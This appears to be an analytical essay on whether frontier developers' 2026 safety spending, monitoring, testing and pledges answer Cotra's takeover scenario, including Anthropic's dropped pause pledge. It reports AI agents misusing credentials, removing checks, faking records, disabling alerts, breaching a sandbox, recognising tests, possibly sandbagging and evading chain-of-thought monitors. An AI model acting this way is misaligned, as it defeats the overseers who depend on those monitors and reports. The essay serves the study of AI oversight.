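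OpenAI's best-known figure measures the compute used by one monitoring system, not its total spending on safety. OpenAI introduced the system for its riskiest work after the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it added about 20% to the compute used by the work it covered. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this. Monitoring therefore takes about a sixth of the compute for covered work (20 of every 120 units), but a smaller share of OpenAI's total, because the system doesn't cover everything. If, hypothetically, it covered a quarter of the company's work, monitoring would use a little under 5% of total compute, including the monitoring itself. If it covered a tenth, the share would be about 2%.

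OpenAI's Mark Chen also said in 2026 that the company had moved 5 to 10% of its compute from training new models to safety. Epoch AI cites testimony by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year. If Chen meant a share of all compute, a transfer lasting a full year would be worth $2.5 billion to $5 billion. If he meant a share of research compute, and research took about half of the total, as Epoch estimated for 2025, it would be worth half as much. The monitoring system may use some of the same compute, so adding the two figures could count it twice.

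Chen's figure is still the most interesting of these because he said what OpenAI gave up, which was compute for training new models. Developers buying more chips every month can increase safety spending without slowing anything else. But taking compute away from training is a sacrifice for a company trying to stay ahead, though its size depends on how long it lasts.

Anthropic gave up staff time, transferring about 150 product engineers in the spring and more than 100 technical staff later. An engineer who repairs access controls may use hardly any chips, so these transfers could be large and leave the 6% almost unchanged. Some of the staff came from the teams that build Anthropic's products. It is hard to judge how much the company gave up without knowing how many technical staff it had or how long people stayed in their new jobs.

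For other developers, total compute is easier to find than the share used for safety. Epoch AI estimates the compute of Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), OpenAI and Anthropic, but its estimates combine research, training and serving customers, and don't show how much goes to safety. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures can't stand in for the rest, and Cotra expected the least cautious developer to matter most.

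### Which claims can spending test?

Spending is good evidence for claim 3, that developers make real efforts on everyday safety, though Cotra granted this claim from the start. Companies would not pay for filters, testers and human feedback on this scale if they did not care whether their models behaved well.

The evidence on claim 4, that developers are not especially vigilant about takeover, is less direct. A budget reflects what a company's leaders prioritize, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both moved resources to safety. OpenAI's monitoring system is more relevant than the larger sums because the company built it to watch its own models, not its customers. A company worried only about criminals and bad publicity would have little reason to pay a fifth more for its internal experiments.

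Spending figures are almost no evidence for or against claim 5, that developers use only basic and obvious measures against takeover. Magma could multiply its evaluators, human feedback and tests by ten and still be relying on Alex's visible behavior. A small team with a way to detect hidden aims would do more to refute the claim. To test the claim with spending data, outsiders would need a breakdown by technique, which neither Anthropic's 6% nor Chen's 5 to 10% includes.

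### A public account of compute

Dean and Larsen proposed on 17 November 2026 that companies account for every hour their chips run. A company would first log each job's owner, chip type, time, and the data or model used. It would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, estimate how much capacity was idle, and use AI and human reviewers to separate work on capabilities from everything else.

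The company would publish the results perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the errors. The report would also describe about 30 projects that the company had classified as unrelated to capability, chosen at random but with larger projects more likely to be picked. An outside auditor would check the report. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false reports carry penalties, beginning with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and moving to financial disclosures when possible. They think executives would then check their figures more carefully to avoid signing something untrue.

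The proposal mainly aims to make a slowdown verifiable. In its illustration, a developer that is not pacing itself spends 66% of its compute on capabilities, including a small amount that serves customers but also supplies training data. A developer that is pacing itself spends 20% on capabilities and 51% on serving customers. The proposal would let this developer keep using its chips and earning money from them while doing less to improve its models.

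Dean and Larsen admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method. It could run experiments on computers it left out of the accounts, or describe capability work as something else. Staff could also mislabel work without planning a fraud, by choosing the more convenient label in every doubtful case. Dean and Larsen think extra checks could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat.

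A 6% error would still let an outsider detect a fall from 66% to 20%. If the 6% means six percentage points of total compute, though, the figure would be much less useful for checking safety spending. In the example, research that doesn't advance capability takes only 4%, so the error could be larger than the amount an outsider wanted to measure. The random sample of projects might be more informative, because readers could see what a company meant by safety and object to it.

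### What would extra safety compute buy?

Even exact figures would not show how much a larger share for safety would help. Gan's model estimates this for a single developer, during a period that begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, capability research initially takes 50% of compute, safety research 5% and customers 45%, and total compute doubles every six months. If nothing changes, the developer completes the period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of permanently losing control of AI.

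Capability advances with the square root of research compute, so halving the research share slows progress to about 71% of its previous pace. Growing compute makes up for some of the loss, and the developer finishes 4.1 months late.

Safety research builds up knowledge, which reduces all later danger in proportion. With a safety share *s*, the developer learns at ½ + ½√(*s* ÷ 5%) times its original speed. The first term is what it would learn anyway, for instance by studying models already in use. The second term has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and nearly tripling it to 14.8% speeds it up by 36%.

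Even so, the extra learning has a large effect because it accumulates. If safety receives 5% of compute, by the end of 18 months knowledge has cut the danger to about 21% of what it would otherwise have been, compared with about 12% if safety receives 14.8%. The table gives some of Gan's results. In every row after the first, customers lose the same amount of service, about two months' worth.

| Who gives up compute | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Probability of catastrophe | Delay |
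|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75.0% | None |
| Customers, at a constant rate | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% | None |
| Customers, early in the period | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% | None |
| Capability research | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% | 1.2 months |

Early safety spending works better because knowledge protects against everything that comes after it, and because customers lose less when compute is taken from them while models are weaker. The best schedule Gan found with paying customers starts with more than a third of all compute in safety and lowers the probability to 51%.

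The last row applies if customers could not use the compute that becomes free once capability research is finished. If they could, a delay would hurt them more, and in Gan's standard case they would do better to give up compute during the period instead. The answer changes again when research takes more than about 64% of compute, because slowing it slightly then causes little delay. Gan concludes from the figures in Anthropic's prospectus that its extra safety compute should come from capability research. That conclusion may not hold, because the 73% includes free users and internal use, and the true research share could be below 64%.

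None of these probabilities is a forecast. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the same example, the risk is 40% if developers have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a training run or deployment is acceptably safe. Gan treats this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause at the beginning and calculates how much a month of safety research must achieve to produce it. The model therefore assumes that safety research works well. If the starting risk is 25%, the best schedule lowers it to about 14%. If the danger continues after the period ends, a constant safety share of about 14.5% leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99%.

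Gan also leaves out much of what makes the choice difficult for a real company. The model represents competition only through a rule that no stage may arrive more than 12 months late, and the developer has no profit motive. Customers' losses are measured with an index rather than in money, and compute grows at the same rate whatever a regulator does.

One result depends less on the exact numbers. Gan tested rules that a regulator must set before knowing how productive safety research is. With the budget in the table, a good rule came within 0.15 percentage points of a fully informed regulator's best choice, as long as safety work did not also advance capability. When it did, the gap rose to as much as 5.9 points. In the model, uncertainty about what counts as safety work, the problem that InstructGPT illustrates, widened this gap more than uncertainty about how well safety work succeeds.

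In Gan's model, spending more on safety can also do harm. If safety research taught the developer nothing, moving compute to it from capability research would raise the risk, because the developer would spend longer with dangerous models without getting better at controlling them. This could happen to a company that used the extra compute only to train away visible misbehaviour, and the risk could be higher still if its models learned to hide what they were doing.

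## Do current safety measures address takeover or only visible behaviour?

Extra safety compute is only as useful as the methods it supports. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had methods that Magma lacked, but they still based most of their training and release decisions on their models' visible behaviour.

### Where Cotra drew the line

In 2022 Cotra called a technique "baseline" if developers had already used it successfully to train leading models. She gave two examples of strategies that were not baseline, and many people were researching both specifically to prevent a takeover.

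One proposal was to give a model feedback on its internal computation instead of its actions. A developer might learn to interpret the activity inside a network and reward or penalise what it finds, or add a term to the training objective that discourages some feature of the computation. Cotra suggested, for example, penalising a model for taking a long time to think of an answer, since extra time might be a sign of lying.

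The other was supervision that keeps up with a model as it becomes more capable, for instance by using AI systems to help people judge work they could not check alone. Cotra required that models in training be "reliably unable" to find ways to deceive their supervisors, but she had no strong evidence that this was feasible. She acknowledged that the boundary between these ideas and ordinary training was fuzzy. She expected ordinary training to absorb simple elements of them, since WebGPT already let people question an AI, which is arguably a basic form of such help.

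Both of her examples are ways of training a model, but many of the measures developers have added since 2022 monitor a model or restrict what it can access. These measures can still count against the naive safety effort assumption if they limit the damage a model can do.

### Seven measures

Developers still shape a model's conduct mainly through feedback, but they now write down the principles behind it, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. People or other models grade answers against these principles, and training makes answers that comply more likely. Written principles make the grading more consistent, but the grader still judges an answer without knowing what produced it. Magma also gave its evaluators clear instructions, so Cotra would have counted this as a naive measure.

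Adversarial testing means trying to provoke bad behaviour before somebody else does. Magma did this with artificial temptations, while OpenAI has automated the search. *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes how OpenAI gives "auditor" agents considerable compute to look for ways a model might misbehave. An auditor changes the task or the environment, observes the response and adapts its next attempt. Auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

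Some audits and monitors examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can train a classifier to recognise the activation patterns that accompany, say, an attempt to steal data. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began running such classifiers on every token (fragment of text) that its stronger models produced while using tools in training and tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This goes beyond the 2022 baseline, but OpenAI described the classifiers as monitors, whereas Cotra had in mind feedback that changes the model's computation. Monitoring may be safer, because a model penalised for suspicious activations might learn to produce different ones while doing the same thing.

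In chain-of-thought monitoring, another model usually reads a model's written reasoning, which can reveal an intention before that model acts on it. Magma asked Alex to justify its choices to evaluators, and this would have rewarded justifications that sounded acceptable. Current practice is more careful. OpenAI advises developers to hide the written reasoning from the automated graders that set rewards, so that training does not teach models to disguise it, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

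Isolation limits what a model can affect. Developers run the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and block its internet access. Cotra's story already included this measure. While the naive company Magma trained its model, Alex, it kept Alex on its own servers and did not let it exchange information freely with the internet. Cotra also assumed that engineers could easily shut Alex down. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that reached real systems in 2026 were less tightly confined than Alex was in training. However, Magma lifted the restriction when it deployed Alex, while OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to restrict some models in use.

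A safety case is an argument that a training run or deployment is acceptably safe. It does not change the model. Its value depends on the evidence behind it and on whether the developer stops when the argument fails.

Finally, developers use AI agents for alignment research. The agents propose a fix for a fault, run experiments and compare the results. This could help supervision keep up with more capable models, as Cotra hoped, if the agents are trustworthy and researchers can measure success.

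| Measure | What it acts on | Naive by the standards of 2022? | Can a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback training with written principles | Behaviour | Yes | Only through later tests of the model |
| Adversarial testing | Behaviour | Yes, apart from the newest automated auditors | Yes. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests |
| Audits and monitors that read internal states | Internal computation | No | Alerts can pause training or internal use |
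| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Written reasoning | Partly | Alerts can pause training or internal use |
| Isolation of training runs | Access to the world | Yes | A breach halted OpenAI's training and testing of its strongest models |
| Safety cases | Decisions, using evidence from the other measures | No | Intended to decide whether training continues, but still in development |
| Automated alignment research | Behaviour or internal computation, depending on the project | No | No. It produces methods |

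A bad test result does not automatically stop a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice.

### OpenAI's layers of protection

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes four layers of protection and how they apply in research, internal deployment and external deployment: alignment of the model, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. Several imperfect layers can be much safer than one good layer if no single weakness defeats them all.

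In the research stage, OpenAI relies heavily on containment. It concluded from the Hugging Face attack that a sandbox alone cannot hold a highly capable model, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It then rebuilt its research systems so that environments for training frontier models have no live internet connection and sit behind sandboxes, virtual machines, and network and cloud boundaries. Even so, an agent reached an outside chatbot on 20 September by exploiting a faulty network setting. The pause that followed lasted 11 days.

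OpenAI also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research projects don't each need their own off switch. Deciding to give the order can take much longer. Under rules announced in August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If a breach of a critical security boundary seemed likely, staff then had up to 30 more minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and had to pause the activity if they could not. An ambiguous case could run for about an hour, a long time for software agents but much shorter than the days that passed before OpenAI identified its agents in July.

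When OpenAI deploys a model internally, its staff can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledges that the risk rises at this stage, so it relies more on the model's alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring. The monitoring focuses on attempts to get round security restrictions or send sensitive data to unauthorised destinations.

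This stage most resembles the part of Cotra's story in which copies of Alex do research. *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September 2026, OpenAI's researchers were getting 3.1 days of agent work for each day of their own. Useful research agents need access, so OpenAI has to weaken containment where it uses them most. Monitoring can also fail in ordinary ways. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts. OpenAI said the agent had misread the instruction as covering monitoring notifications, but a model with hostile aims would also have reason to disable the alerts.

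OpenAI wrote in its GPT-6.2 system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that its safeguards for external deployment cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by models during otherwise legitimate work. It tightened access to the more permissive versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, and planned to offer fewer refusals on cybersecurity only to a small, separately approved group. These limits protect mainly against misuse by people, and OpenAI depends more on monitoring and on blocking particular actions to guard against a model with its own aims.

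OpenAI has also proposed a way to connect these layers to decisions about training. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines recommend that developers set limits on how often a model may recognise tests, and stop when it exceeds them. Developers should also store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them, and attack their own sandboxes using versions of the model in training.

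These are serious proposals that go beyond anything Magma would have considered. But OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The September guidelines also covered only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. By November OpenAI was introducing a safety-case process that called for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, though much of that evidence would still be behavioural.

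### What supports Anthropic's "very low" risk?

Anthropic rates each new model for alignment risk, the danger from the model's own aims and conduct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, rated this risk very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the more capable Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes the company's rating for that model as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

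Magma would not have produced such a rating. Anthropic routinely tests for high-stakes misalignment under its Responsible Scaling Policy, along with chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research, according to its May 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8. The company also admits that the risk has risen.

Anthropic based its assessment of Opus 5 partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. It noted that Opus 5 was not more capable overall. This reasoning holds if the earlier judgement was right, but if it was wrong, the new assessment repeats the mistake. The failure of Anthropic's pre-release checks on Mythos 5 doesn't show that the Opus 5 rating was wrong, but it shows that the company's reassuring assessments could miss something important.

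Anthropic's earlier *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 explains in more detail what supports a low rating. In it, the company considered whether the model might secretly undermine the people using it, and based its argument on three claims.

Anthropic argued that a dangerous model was unlikely in the first place, citing its experience with earlier models, the incentives in its training, and the difficulty of producing a research model that is coherently or subtly misaligned. The incentives argument depends on knowing what training rewards, and the faulty environments Anthropic found in spring 2026 show that a developer can be wrong about this.

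The direct evidence is Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6, which found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, only limited misalignment in particular contexts. Anthropic also considered whether training had contaminated the tests, or whether optimising for them had made them less reliable (Goodhart's law). Cotra's objection to behavioural safety is largely about the second problem, which Anthropic thought posed little significant risk.

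The remaining claim is that Opus 4.6 could not undermine the assessment. Anthropic discussed the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, its awareness of being evaluated, and how realistic the tests were. This is sensible evidence about a model with modest abilities, but it weakens as those abilities improve, so Anthropic will eventually need a different argument.

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6, but wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* (thezvi) that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and would not reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. The Opus 5 results are mixed. In the replica of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5 but still took severely harmful actions in some runs.

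### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. Because the increase happened within one run, differences between separately trained models can't explain it. It is a warning that developers can make their tests less informative by continuing to train.

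Such a rate can miss some cases, because a model can recognise a test without showing it. OpenAI reported in the GPT-6.2 system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz noted that the older model was already highly aware, sometimes silently, and concluded that without a change of course future versions will always recognise when they are being tested. The trend makes his conclusion plausible, but no test can directly establish that a model recognises tests if it gives no sign.

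Both GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, though they more often left out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Mowshowitz took the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI was losing ground, because he expected tests to become more misleading and the challenges to grow. He was judging the tests, not measuring a decline in alignment, but his argument shows why a steady score from a more capable model is less reassuring than it looks.

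OpenAI tries to check its tests against how models behave in real use. In one study, models with high rates of "metagaming", OpenAI's term for reasoning about what a test or its grader rewards, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. This somewhat surprised OpenAI, since one would expect a model to behave better when it recognizes that it is being watched. OpenAI found that a model's guess about a test's purpose could help explain the difference. For example, a model that infers that a test measures persistence might continue past a warning it would obey in production.

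The same study found that models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in production, so the tests were still useful for comparing models. But a developer deciding whether to deploy a very capable system needs to know how it will behave on rare occasions when the stakes are high, and a ranking is not enough to establish that. The models also adapted their behaviour to a guess about the examiner. In this case that made them look worse than they were, but a model with something to hide would adapt to look better than it is.

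OpenAI has tried to make it harder for models to recognise its tests. It takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. If the task involves tools, another language model imitates their responses, using a snapshot of the files and a record of what originally happened. This covers more realistic work than invented scenarios do. But the simulated responses can contain inconsistencies, and OpenAI acknowledges that more capable models are better at spotting them, so the tests may become easier to recognise as models improve.

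Models may also deliberately do worse on tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results were inconsistent. Some of OpenAI's high-level tests showed a slight decline, while among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found both gains and losses. Mowshowitz's best guess was that the model detected that it was being evaluated and was less inclined to do well. Tests can disagree for many other reasons, so this is weak evidence of sandbagging. Sandbagging would undermine the frontier safety frameworks as well as the alignment tests, because the frameworks require safeguards only after tests show that a model is dangerous.

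### Reasoning that monitors cannot follow

Chain-of-thought monitoring partly addressed evaluation awareness, where a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. The model may write down this suspicion, and a reader can then discount the good behaviour. This only works if the model writes the reasoning that actually guides it.

OpenAI had already acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. It reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's was harder still, because the model was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz saw no plan to fix this and expected chain-of-thought monitoring to soon have little value where it matters most. He conceded that, for now, monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

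The tests measured what the model could do, and they are not evidence that it hid anything in daily use. But a monitor is meant to guard against a model that would hide something, so the model's ability to evade it matters even if the model has never had a reason to do so. Developers can't make up for this by rewarding clearer or more honest-looking reasoning, because that would encourage the disguise they want to prevent.

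The loss would be smaller if monitors of internal activations also improved. At OpenAI, activation classifiers flag possible problems, and automated investigators then examine the model's reasoning and actions. A classifier can detect something the model never wrote down, but only if it fits a pattern that researchers have learned to associate with trouble. Researchers also know less about how to check for missed problems, because they have no written record to compare the classifier's results with.

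Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared capability thresholds that developers could cross only after showing they had adequate safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). For the first threshold, they proposed criteria focused on whether people can monitor the models, because OpenAI had found that monitoring becomes harder as capability rises.

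### Can targeted methods fix known failures?

Some evidence, however, suggests that AI labour can speed up at least some alignment work. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, AI agents that looked for and tested remedies themselves mitigated all ten of the model failures they targeted. In an earlier project, Claude agents far outperformed two human researchers on a well-defined problem.

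It also weakens the pessimistic view that misaligned behaviour is too deep-rooted to change. A critic could reply that Magma also removed every failure it found. The difference would lie in whether a remedy changes the cause of a failure or only its appearance, which is hard to settle when success is measured by a test of behaviour. The agents also had known failures to target, whereas Cotra's argument concerns a failure that nobody has identified, so a perfect record on ten known failures is only indirect evidence about it.

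Finding new failures is at least as important as fixing known ones. OpenAI's auditors are designed to find new failures, and they have found behaviour that its fixed tests missed. OpenAI confirms each such finding and creates a new fixed test from it, which it can use to compare models and try out remedies. The process improves with use, and it can also test whether the sandbox and monitors would have caught the behaviour. But OpenAI says it plans to make auditing "a core source of evidence" for its safety cases, which implies that it was not one yet at the end of 2026.

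### Are developers vigilant about takeover?

Claim 4, that developers are not especially vigilant about takeover, described OpenAI better in 2025 than in late 2026. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracked AI capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and set thresholds that required safeguards. It listed sandbagging, undermining safeguards and autonomous replication only as research categories, for which it was still developing threat models and tests. OpenAI was aware of abilities that a takeover would require, but it had no release rule based on them.

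OpenAI's later documents address the danger more directly. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control as including cases where people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, or where a model evades its developer's controls. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI considered how a model might corrupt the research on which later safety decisions depend. The model could alter test results, plant weaknesses in research software or mislead researchers about experiments, and each contribution might look like ordinary work. OpenAI also considered whether research agents could obtain credentials or model weights. These are early steps in the kind of scenario Cotra described, and a company merely protecting its reputation would have little reason to analyse them.

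OpenAI has also invited outsiders to look for covert misconduct by its models. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo Research are to work inside the company for four months and assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that researchers from another firm, Goodfire, will analyse the internal workings of models during training.

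Anthropic's alignment ratings and sabotage reports likewise concern the danger that Magma ignored. The company also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. These fixes would help against thieves as well as models. Together, this evidence makes claim 4 false for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026, but it doesn't settle the matter for other developers.

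Claim 5, that developers use only basic and obvious measures, is false if taken literally. In 2022, no developer routinely used classifiers that monitor activations at every token or AI auditors that devise their own tests. But Cotra's concern was whether a company had measures that would still work against a model clever enough to pass every test. Most of the measures that have stopped a release or a training run, such as internal behavioural tests and the response to a sandbox breach, are similar to those Magma uses in Cotra's scenario.

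The more advanced measures are in partial use or under development. OpenAI uses activation classifiers to raise alarms but relies on other evidence to decide whether a model is aligned. Its safety cases are unfinished and do not yet rely heavily on auditing. Neither company has shown that its supervision reliably keeps up with its models, which was Cotra's condition for leaving the baseline. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote three days after the release of GPT-6 Astra began that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The UK AI Security Institute also judged in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems.

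Apollo's work at OpenAI may test claim 5 better than the companies' own descriptions do. OpenAI's findings about GPT-6.2 Astra already cast doubt on the last claim Apollo will assess, that monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion. If Apollo cannot confirm that claim, OpenAI will have to depend more on containment and on reading models' internal states, but it has to loosen containment whenever it wants a model to do useful research.

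## Can developers be held to their safety promises?

OpenAI chose Apollo to assess it and will decide what to do about the findings. Developers have similar control over most of their safety promises, because they write the rules, run the tests and can change both. This matters for claim 2, that developers will not pause before they have models capable of takeover. No developers are known to have reached that point, so their promises are among the few direct signs of what they would do.

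### One threshold, from test to safeguard

Developers use frontier safety frameworks to decide what they will do with a dangerous model before they have one and could profit from it. For example, Anthropic has acted on its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which a model crosses if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons.

Under its safety policy in force in 2025, Anthropic had to test its models thoroughly after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) or after six months of improvements in the later stages of training. If it could not then make the case that a model was still far enough from the capability threshold, its ASL-3 safeguards applied. Anthropic (2026) describes the four layers it had planned to protect models in use: limits on who gets access, classifiers that screen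 requests and answers in real time, slower programs that look for threats afterwards, and a quick response to newly discovered ways around the restrictions. Separate controls would protect the weights from theft. In May 2025, Anthropic turned the safeguards on for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer make the case that the model was far enough from the threshold.

This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the result depends on the quality of the tests. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found several lapses. One round of tests had finished three days late, which hardly matters, but some tests had omitted basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. A model tested like this looks further from the threshold than it is. Anthropic thought the resulting risk was low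 and began tracking such gaps. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushing them.

Anthropic's threshold for sabotage is closer to the danger that Cotra described, and much harder to test. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access, independence and capacity for deception to make a later global catastrophe much more likely. A developer should argue strongly that its systems won't do this, though at first the argument may rest mostly on their inability to do it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes this argument at length, claiming that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also lists reasons for doubt, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

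### The pledge to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the pledge changed, still summarised the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The summary did not make this commitment depend on what competitors did.

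Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" its recommendations for the industry "unilaterally".

For ordinary chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's own plan is close to what it recommends for developers, and it expects to meet both. The two differ most for AI that can automate research, the stage at which Cotra's story becomes dangerous. For such AI, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong case that its models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves, and that even the best-equipped states could not misuse or steal them. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research, records of all critical development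 work, systematic alignment assessments and externally reviewed reports, but Anthropic makes no guarantee about how safe such AI would be.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, mainly those involving "highly capable" models, which could fully automate the work of large, leading research teams or speed it up dramatically. Its working test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

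| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed until it does |
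| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the others, though it isn't in Anthropic's list, and it is the situation the racing forward assumption describes. Anthropic's strongest promise applies only when it is clearly ahead. Amodei has said the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so it would be hard to find clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up.

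Version 3.0 also added duties for Anthropic, which must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering its public models and any internal models that do large-scale research on their own. If Anthropic goes ahead mainly because rivals would create similar risks anyway, the report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company. Roughly once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

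Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it grades itself against. Although Anthropic says these are not hard commitments, they can still produce results. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reported in October that it had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. Its goal had been to build one by January 2027 that did at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. This goal concerns misuse by people, and Anthropic itself judged whether it had been met.

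### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic argued that one company's caution does not determine how much danger the world faces. It said that if it paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It admitted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company had also hoped its policy would lead to voluntary industry standards or inform laws, and that it concluded only some of this had happened.

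Another reason is that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this incentive arose because crossing one could require very costly safeguards or a pause. Two weeks before the rules changed, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but said that a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out and that the decision required more subjective judgement than it would like.

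Karnofsky, who had described the careful Magma in 2022, later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) took significant responsibility for the change. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. But he acknowledged that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. A commenter on the post recalled an earlier description of such commitments, in which developers would delay if they needed time to put safeguards in place, and thought it would be odd if this had secretly meant "unless others are not delaying".

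Critics accepted some of Anthropic's reasoning. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told *Time* that the change was understandable but perhaps a bad sign. He worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment to raise the alarm. Mowshowitz was grateful that Anthropic had announced the change in advance, but he argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had broken promises people relied on, making it harder for companies and governments to trust each other later. In a follow-up, he called the new text a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

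Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares Anthropic's valuation when it made the pledge, about $4 billion, with its valuation when it dropped the pledge, $380 billion. The article does not claim that money caused the change. It finds it more worrying that the reasoning was sound, and that the strongest promise in the industry could disappear without anyone lying once it became a disadvantage.

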